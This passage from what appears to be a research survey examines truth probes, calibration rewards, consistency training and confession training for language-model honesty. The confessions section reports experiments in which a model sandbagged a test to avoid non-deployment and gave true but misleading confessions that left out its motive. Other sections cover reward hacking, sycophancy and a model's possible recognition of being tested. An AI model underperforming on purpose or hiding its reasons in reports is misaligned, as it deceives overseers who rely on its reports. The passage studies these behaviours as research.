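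*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives no formal definition of knowledge, but it lists several signs that a model knows the answer to a question. The question should be about something definite in the world. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably vary with that thing, and the model should perform better because it does. The model should also understand how people use the relevant words. This last condition matters when the question is whether Mary Ann Evans wrote *Middlemarch*. George Eliot was Evans's pen name, so any feature that varies with whether Eliot wrote the novel also varies with whether Evans did. Without the last condition, a model that had never connected the two names might count as knowing that Evans wrote it.

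The Alignment Research Center's later proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish cases where a model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that tampering will make the diamond appear to stay. A method that did this could warn of tampering without translating every question into the model's terms.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without using anyone's answers, which would remove the incentive to imitate human mistakes. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts with pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A program runs the model on both and records its activations. It rescales the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the difference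 between those two words doesn't dominate. A probe then turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the following loss, summed over all pairs:

$$\left[p(x^+) - \big(1 - p(x^-)\big)\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Here $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ are the probe's probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term is 0 when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second term stops the probe from making the first term 0 by always returning 0.5.

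| "Yes" text | "No" text | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is a problem for reading the probe's output as a credence. A model that is 60% confident that cats are mammals is coherent, but the probe gets a lower loss by reporting certainty. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that only the overall size of a linear probe's weights affects how confident its outputs are. Even a probe that found the right feature could therefore be far too confident.

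The loss enforces only one of the rules that coherent credences obey, the rule for negation. It does not constrain how credences relate across paraphrases or between a statement and its consequences. Burns and colleagues conjectured that the negation rule would be enough to identify truth, because few other features in a language model were likely to satisfy it.

### Features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the rule perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two values always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on whether cats are mammals.

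The theorem shows that such probes are possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In practice, what a probe learns depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt about a film review. The probe was supposed to detect whether the review was positive, but its accuracy fell to chance (50%). In many of the 50 training runs, it learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

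Another experiment came closer to the human simulator. The prompt said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt only described Alice's general outlook, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the topic that outlook concerned. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

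The researchers planted these distractions, so the results don't show how often a probe would go wrong on ordinary text. But they do undermine the reason for trusting a probe when it is right. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a calculation that a standard method for finding the main direction of variation, with no consistency rule, was 97% to 98% as effective in the original experiments. This suggests that much of the probe's success came from the paired texts and ordinary pattern-finding, and that the consistency rule may have added little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that rescaling removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

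Training on labelled statements gives a probe more guidance, but it may still learn the wrong feature. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier test of probes trained on statements without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When they added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that accompanied truth in the original statements, perhaps that the words often occur together, which is equally true of "Paris is not the capital of France".

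### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no single test is enough, and propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, at least to a degree, to count as a belief. They leave open whether the objects of belief are sentences or propositions, but some of the standards imply how finely those objects should be distinguished.

| Standard | What it requires | Grain it presupposes |
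|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It marks sentences correctly where the model should know the answer | None, since each sentence needs only a truth value |
| Coherence | It treats rewordings alike and obeys the rules of probability | Paraphrase classes for rewordings, and contents linked by entailment for the rules of probability |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding it works for every subject | None, since it concerns how the model stores truth |
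| Use | The model relies on it when deciding what to write | Contents coarse enough for a belief to affect related tasks |

Coherence is the strongest requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein say that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should receive the same confidence because they express the same state of affairs. On the possible-worlds view, this principle would also require equal confidence in every theorem of mathematics. They can avoid this result because they treat coherence as a matter of degree, so a model may be incoherent about hard theorems and still have beliefs.

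Even perfect coherence would not show that a probe detects a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "true at world *w*" is a coherent property for any possible world *w*. Suppose Charlotte Brontë wrote *Middlemarch* in one such world. A probe for truth in that world would label the claim that Eliot wrote the book false, and the claims that Brontë wrote it and that a woman wrote it true. Its labels would follow the rules of probability for both specific and general claims, but it would be wrong about the author. Testing for accuracy rules out this probe, but not one that detects claims that are both true and easy to check online, because researchers have to test probes on claims of that kind.

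The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which even affirmative and negative statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions. The probes' AUROC on unseen TruthfulQA questions was between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models. On three other tests, it averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 in the eight models they compared. Training on several tests together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models.

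Cho and colleagues also report apparent latent knowledge. On TruthfulQA, the yes-no probability had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64 in four models, while the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. The models' internal states apparently separated truth from misconception when their verdicts did not. But a probe trained on labelled misconceptions might instead have learned to recognize popular misconceptions, and its poor results on other tests fit that explanation. On those tests, one model's yes-no probability did about as well as a similar classifier based on that model's internal states.

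Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. If a model stopped representing "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, it should become less likely to recommend an umbrella on a rainy day. Cho and colleagues shifted the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along the direction their probe had found, and its error rate on TruthfulQA ranged from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Shifting them along random directions made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to use whatever the probe detects, although the effect is modest.

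### Probes on reworded statements

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether truth probes still work when the text is reworded. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on answers in their original wording, and it reached an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports that the AUROC of a different kind of probe fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions.

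The rewordings in the first study were very mild. Cho and colleagues either left each answer as it was or put one of four phrases in front of it, such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put,". The probe also took its input from the last token, which was the same in every version. "George Eliot" and "Simply put, George Eliot" differ much less than "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" do, or even than two ordinary paraphrases do.

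Cho and colleagues describe the result as a 7.2% drop, but they measure it from 0.998, the probe's score on the questions used to train it. Most of that drop comes from moving to new questions. The same model's probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen questions in their original wording, so the added phrases lowered the AUROC by about 0.014, which is within the variation between test runs.

Zolfaghari used real rewordings, which replaced individual words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back. But Zolfaghari trained the probe to tell apart the activations of two versions of each of five models, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. The probe could succeed by recognising which version produced the activations, so it was not a truth probe in the usual sense.

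Unseen questions alone probably don't explain the drop to between 0.52 and 0.59. When Zolfaghari kept the training and test questions separate in the main experiment, the AUROC fell by less than 0.02. Four of the five models also scored above 0.99 on a different test covering subjects such as physics and world history. However, Zolfaghari doesn't report a score for the rewording test's 106 questions in their original wording, so we can't tell how much of the drop rewording caused.

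Another possible cause is a change in the models. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and warns that the fine-tuned versions in the rewording test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. This could matter a great deal, because a probe could also distinguish two versions fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Fine-tuning itself evidently leaves detectable traces in a model. A probe that had learned the traces in one pair of models would work on physics questions with that pair but fail on a differently tuned pair, even without any rewording.

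The scores make it doubtful that rewording explains the probe's failure. Replacing a few words (AUROC 0.53 to 0.59) lowered performance almost as much as translating the whole question into another language and back (0.52 to 0.58). It would also be odd for a probe to work on an entirely new subject but fail because of a synonym. A change in the pair of models would explain both facts, though only a test with the original wording could confirm it.

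The two results are therefore compatible, and neither provides much evidence about whether a truth probe responds to strings or to paraphrase classes. A better test would apply one probe to one unchanged model, using unseen statements in their original wording and in several real paraphrases. The difference between those scores would show how much rewording reduces the probe's performance. Even if the difference in AUROC were small, the probe's outputs for individual statements could still have changed substantially, since AUROC measures only ranking.

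### Probes in context

A probe's output can change with the context around the same statement. Schouten and colleagues gave models school science questions with proposed answers, such as that New York has its shortest period of daylight in December. Before the answer, they sometimes placed a relevant premise, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere". A credence in the answer should rise when evidence for it comes first, and the probes' outputs usually did. But the outputs also changed when the researchers replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters.

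On Llama 2 7B, irrelevant text shifted the probes' output about 0.7 to 1.2 times as much as the real premise did. Training the probes on examples that included premises reduced this ratio to between 0.4 and 0.8. These figures are averages of ratios, so they may exaggerate the problem. If a real premise moves the output by 0.02 and an irrelevant one by 0.04, the ratio is 2 although both shifts are tiny. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with any view of grain, because the answer keeps the same string, meaning and consequences, and random characters are no evidence about daylight in New York.

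Relevant context also makes it unclear whose belief a probe detects. Schouten and colleagues told an instruction-tuned model and its pretrained version that a premise was correct or incorrect. In the later layers, the probe's output depended more on what the text said about the premise in the tuned model than in the pretrained one. A probe on such a model may track what is true according to the text, as the earlier probes tracked what was true according to Alice. Slocum and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity. Their probe classified claims in a prompt as true, although the model often abandoned those claims when challenged.

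Schouten and colleagues also tested whether changing the representation of one claim affects the model's confidence in its consequences. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the internal representation of each premise from the "true" side towards the "false" side, by the full average distance between true and false statements. The probability of answers that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers that conflicted with it rose. Because the text stayed the same, this is good evidence that the direction helps carry confidence from a claim to its consequences. But a change of about ten points after such a large shift suggests that most of the inference depends on something else.

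## What honesty training rewards

A truth probe is meant to detect a belief that a model already has. Developers can also train a model to say what it believes, but they can't directly compare its words with its beliefs. They have to reward something they can observe, such as agreement with an answer key, the model's other answers, or a judge's view of what the model did. They also have to decide which answers count as the same.

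### Rewards for accurate confidence

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, which helps to explain why such training often leaves models overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write a confidence $q$ after each answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

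$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer has a probability $p$ of matching, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term vanishes only when the model states its real chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
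| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The first term, $p^2$, rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty would bring that problem back even with the reward for correctness, because an honest answer with a 0.5 chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while the absurd answer would earn 0.

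Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the usual reward, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other tests, its average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the usual reward and 0.40 before any reward training. The trained model's confidences in competing answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but often to more than 1 elsewhere.

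The reward trains the model to report how likely the marking program is to accept its answer. On HotpotQA, the program required an exact string match with the answer key. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Ann Evans, wrote *Middlemarch*. Suppose it also gives a 90% probability that the key would list her as "George Eliot" and 10% that it would list her as "Mary Ann Evans". The confidence that scores best is then 0.855 for the answer "George Eliot" and 0.095 for "Mary Ann Evans". A reader who saw "Mary Ann Evans, 10%" would conclude that the model thought she probably didn't write the book, but the number is low mainly because the key probably uses her other name. For mathematics, the researchers used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, so the same formula trained confidence in the answer's value rather than its exact string.

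The formula also doesn't reward sincerity. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in answers that are right 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.45 if it reports 0.9 and 0.49 if it reports 0.7. Training might lower the credence to 0.7 or only teach the model to write a lower number, and the reward is the same either way.

### Agreement across wordings

Rewarding agreement between a model's answers doesn't require an answer key. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts that differed only in an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that they like answer A. One method trained the model to give the same answer with the cue as it had given without it. A second trained it to have similar internal activations on both prompts. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt users' mistaken opinions.

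This training uses the model's own answer as the target, whether or not it is right. If a model answers that Brontë wrote *Middlemarch* when the user hasn't suggested an author, the training rewards it for still answering Brontë when a user suggests Eliot. The first method also trains the model on the exact text of its earlier answer, although the aim is only to preserve the answer's content. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) instead rewards a set of answers to paraphrased questions for being similar to one another, so differently worded answers can still earn the reward.

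*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) explains why pretraining doesn't produce this agreement by itself. Suppose two authors each wrote half of a body of text. One credits *Middlemarch* to Eliot and wrote 60% of the formal passages and 40% of the informal ones. The other denies that Eliot wrote it. A network that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim that Eliot wrote the novel a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is informal. Someone could buy a ticket that pays $1 if Eliot wrote it at the informal price and sell the same ticket at the formal price, making $0.20 whoever wrote the book. More text wouldn't close the gap, because style is evidence about which author is writing, even though a user's choice of style isn't evidence about who wrote the novel.

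Dragonevskiy then trained a small Qwen model on factual questions while penalising mismatches between its credences in a claim and its negation, and between its credences in Russian and English forms of the same question. The mismatch on negation almost disappeared. But two of the four runs ended with the model either giving everything a credence of 0.5 or giving extreme credences that agreed with one another and had little to do with the truth. Both outcomes avoid the penalty entirely. Contrast-consistent search, which also relies on negation, needed a second term in its loss to stop the model from giving everything 0.5.

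Adding a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known mostly solved the problem. Eight of ten runs were then stable, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly better than the 83.2% from training on facts alone. With the Brier penalty but no mismatch penalty, the model's answers to the two forms of a question agreed no better than with ordinary training. So the labels kept the model close to the truth, while the mismatch penalty made its answers agree across the two forms. When the same method was used on a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs still collapsed.

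### Agreement with consequences

In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) trained models to be coherent and complete. A model is coherent if the statements to which it gives high probability can all be true together, and complete if it also gives high probability to whatever those statements imply. The method starts from a seed text, has the model write further texts that the seed supports or contradicts, and trains the model on a consistent selection of these texts.

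In this definition, "high probability" has to mean something like a high probability of calling the statement true. It can't mean the probability of the string, because at most one complete answer to a given prompt can have a probability above 0.5, whereas a single claim has endless consequences. The method also uses a looser relation than entailment. For example, one seed is the claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, and one of the texts it supports is the claim that the UK is famous for country music, which is likely given the seed but doesn't follow from it. The example also illustrates that training can spread a falsehood as easily as a truth. This is useful for testing whether a model absorbs new information, but it means the method doesn't protect against a false seed.

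*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a later method in which one model lists the implications of a passage and another is trained on up to 30 of them together with the passage. The training covers only consequences that the first model lists. A possible-worlds theorist would say that anyone who believes the passage already believes all of its consequences.

### A general definition of self-consistency

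Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that all these methods are versions of one procedure. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect a fault that lies in the relation between two answers. They propose scoring groups of answers with a function $\phi$, which in its simplest form is

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)\right] - 1$$

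Here $R$ is a relation between two prompts, and $S$ is the relation that should hold between their answers when $R$ holds. The score is −1 if $R$ holds and $S$ doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The higher a model's average score, the more self-consistent it is. The paper applies this idea to eight cases, sometimes with a different scoring function.

| Case study | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Answers to one question from users with different opinions |
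| Factual consistency | Verdicts on a new fact and on claims that contradict it |
| Causal mechanisms | The model's account of its internal workings and the effect of altering them |
| Written reasoning | The factors that the reasoning cites and the effect of changing them |
| Calibration | The model's forecast of its success on a question and its actual success rate |
| Self-red-teaming | A prompt that the model offers as one that will make it break a rule, and its response to that prompt |
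| Hypothesis generation | A rule that the model states and the predictions it makes |
| Learning from its own feedback | The model's grades for its answers and the answers it tends to give |

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing $R$ and $S$, and the choice of $S$ determines how finely answers are distinguished. For sycophancy, two answers agree if they mean the same thing. For paraphrased prompts, Pres, Li and colleagues suggest that string matching is enough in practice, but it would count "George Eliot" and "It was George Eliot" as a disagreement.

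The rule for factual consistency is flawed as written because it requires opposite verdicts on any two contradictory claims. "Charlotte Brontë alone wrote *Middlemarch*" and "Jane Austen alone wrote *Middlemarch*" can't both be true, but both are false, so the rule would penalise a model that correctly rejects both. Applying the rule only when the model accepts one of the claims would fix this.

Pres, Li and colleagues don't want models to be perfectly consistent. They warn that a model could avoid contradictions by saying very little, and they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for accuracy or helpfulness. They also worry that a consistent model might become too rigid where context ought to matter, and that human judges can mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Their most speculative worry is that strong pressure to be consistent could lead a model to form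 a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise when it is being tested. They answer that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee, and might report an intention to deceive.

### Matching a self-description to behaviour

Training can remove a mismatch between what a model says about itself and what it does by changing either one. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tried both. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of named, biased coins. At first it could produce the right mixture of heads and tails for a coin but could not state the coin's bias. It was then trained with rewards for stating biases that fitted its own flips. On coins left out of this training, the fit rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be exact agreement.

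This training brings a stated probability into line with a frequency, which in effect makes Matta and colleagues' premise of sampling faithfulness closer to true. That is appropriate for a coin, since the flips are supposed to reflect its bias. If the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*, the training would teach the model to report how often it gives an answer, and someone would still have to decide whether to count the answers that name Evans.

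In a second experiment, the model described how it handled sensitive requests. Training the descriptions to fit the behaviour raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to fit the descriptions cut harmful responses on a standard test from 15.0% to 0.5%. Only the first method teaches the model to describe itself truthfully, since the second teaches it to act as it said it would.

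### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can earn reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

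On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, not of violations, so if the model had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI reports that nearly all these failures came from confusion, as when the model hadn't noticed a mistake. Such a confession is inaccurate but sincere, and scoring confessions for accuracy doesn't distinguish it from a lie.

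Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to satisfy the judge. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, honesty is the better strategy as long as the judge accepts a true one more than half the time. In one experiment that supports this, a model had to write sentences of 12 and 18 words for a judge that was bad at counting, and it learned to add false word counts in brackets. The same weak judge scored its confessions, yet they became almost perfectly accurate, because pointing out a wrong count is easy.

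The same arithmetic favours lying when the misconduct is subtle. If the judge accepts silence 99% of the time and a true but complicated admission only 95% of the time, silence gets more reward. This is the human simulator problem, with a judge in place of the person watching the video. *Split Personality Training* (2026) deals with a different risk, that honesty training changes the model's ordinary behaviour. It puts the honest reporter in a removable set of weights that is switched off while the main model answers, but the reporter still needs a source of reward.

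### A true confession that misleads

Barak and colleagues found that confession training seemed to make results worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't clearly say it had done so to stay below the limit.

Suppose a model knows all ten answers on such a test but gets six wrong on purpose. Its training has rewarded honest replies to the question "Were any of your answers wrong?"

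| Confession | Is it true? | Reward for reporting errors | Reward for reporting errors and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All ten are right." | No | Low | Low |
| "Six are wrong." | Yes | High | Low |
| "Six are wrong, and I missed them on purpose." | Yes | High | High |

The second confession suggests that the model didn't know the answers, and a reward for reporting errors doesn't discourage it. If the judge sometimes disbelieves the stated motive, the third confession will earn slightly less than the second, so training will favour leaving the motive out.

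Training for agreement across wordings wouldn't help, because "I made six mistakes" is just as misleading. Training on logical consequences wouldn't help either, because getting six answers wrong doesn't entail that the model didn't know them. The reward has to apply to a different proposition, that the model did its best. OpenAI's format covers implicit instructions as well as explicit ones, so it could include the instruction to do one's best, but the judge would still need some way to check the model's reply.

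A scoring rule offers a partial check. The developers could have the model estimate its probability of answering each question correctly when nothing depends on the result, then ask the same questions in ordinary conversations. If the estimate is 0.4 for every question and the model answers them all correctly, a squared-error rule gives a penalty of 0.36 per question. The check fails if the model identifies the later questions as part of the same test.

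### Whether training creates a belief or only agreement

The case for consistency training is that a model can report its beliefs honestly only if it has consistent beliefs to report. If a model gives a claim a credence of 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another, no single number would faithfully report its confidence. Pres, Li and colleagues want a model's factual answers to rest on one internally consistent picture of the world, and training might produce that picture by joining separate fragments of belief.

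In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) present the main counterevidence. They applied seven consistency methods, in 602 runs, to models deliberately trained to misbehave. Training for similar activations cut *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, by 55 percentage points on average, but raised sycophancy by 19 points. Across all seven methods, only a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable habit that pressure for consistency reinforces, while reward hacking takes many forms and is easier to disrupt.

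This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same methods. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, which usually answered clean prompts well, while their own models often misbehaved even on those prompts. Among their Llama models, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in those taught to misbehave right after pretraining, and hardly changed in those that had been instruction-tuned first. They also found that training models on their own answers, without selecting for consistency, reduced reward hacking and didn't increase sycophancy. At least some of the benefit therefore came from something other than consistency.

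Joyce's accuracy argument doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only that for each incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate, not that every coherent set is. If a model has credences of 0.7 in a truth and 0.6 in its negation, changing them to 0 and 1 makes them coherent but worsens the Brier score from 0.45 to 2. Training that rewarded only coherence would reinforce this change.

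Still, a consistent error can be a sincere belief, which an honest model would report. Africa and Mani's results are therefore stronger evidence against using consistency to make models truthful than against using it to make them honest. Their sycophantic models are also consistent only in that they follow one rule, confirming whatever answer the user proposes, which has little to do with belief. Such a model will agree with one user that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, and with another that it is 7. Comparing the two answers would expose the contradiction.

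The loss of evidence is harder to answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that persistent incoherence in seven frontier models was a sign of error, and *Revealed Rationality* notes that Paleka and colleagues found more consistent forecasts to be more accurate. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats disagreement between paraphrases as a practical sign that a model's knowledge is unstable. Training models to pass these checks could remove the inconsistency without correcting the error. Sutradhar and Roger had a similar fear, that their reward had made their measure of belief less trustworthy.

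Checks left out of training can still provide evidence. Dragonevskiy trained on pairs of claims and then tested chains of comparisons, such as whether a model that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Incoherence on these chains fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, with improvement in all ten runs. This suggests that the model learned more than the trained pairs, but incoherence was already very low in the original model. In the first experiment, coherence on conjunctions, which were also left out of training, did not improve.
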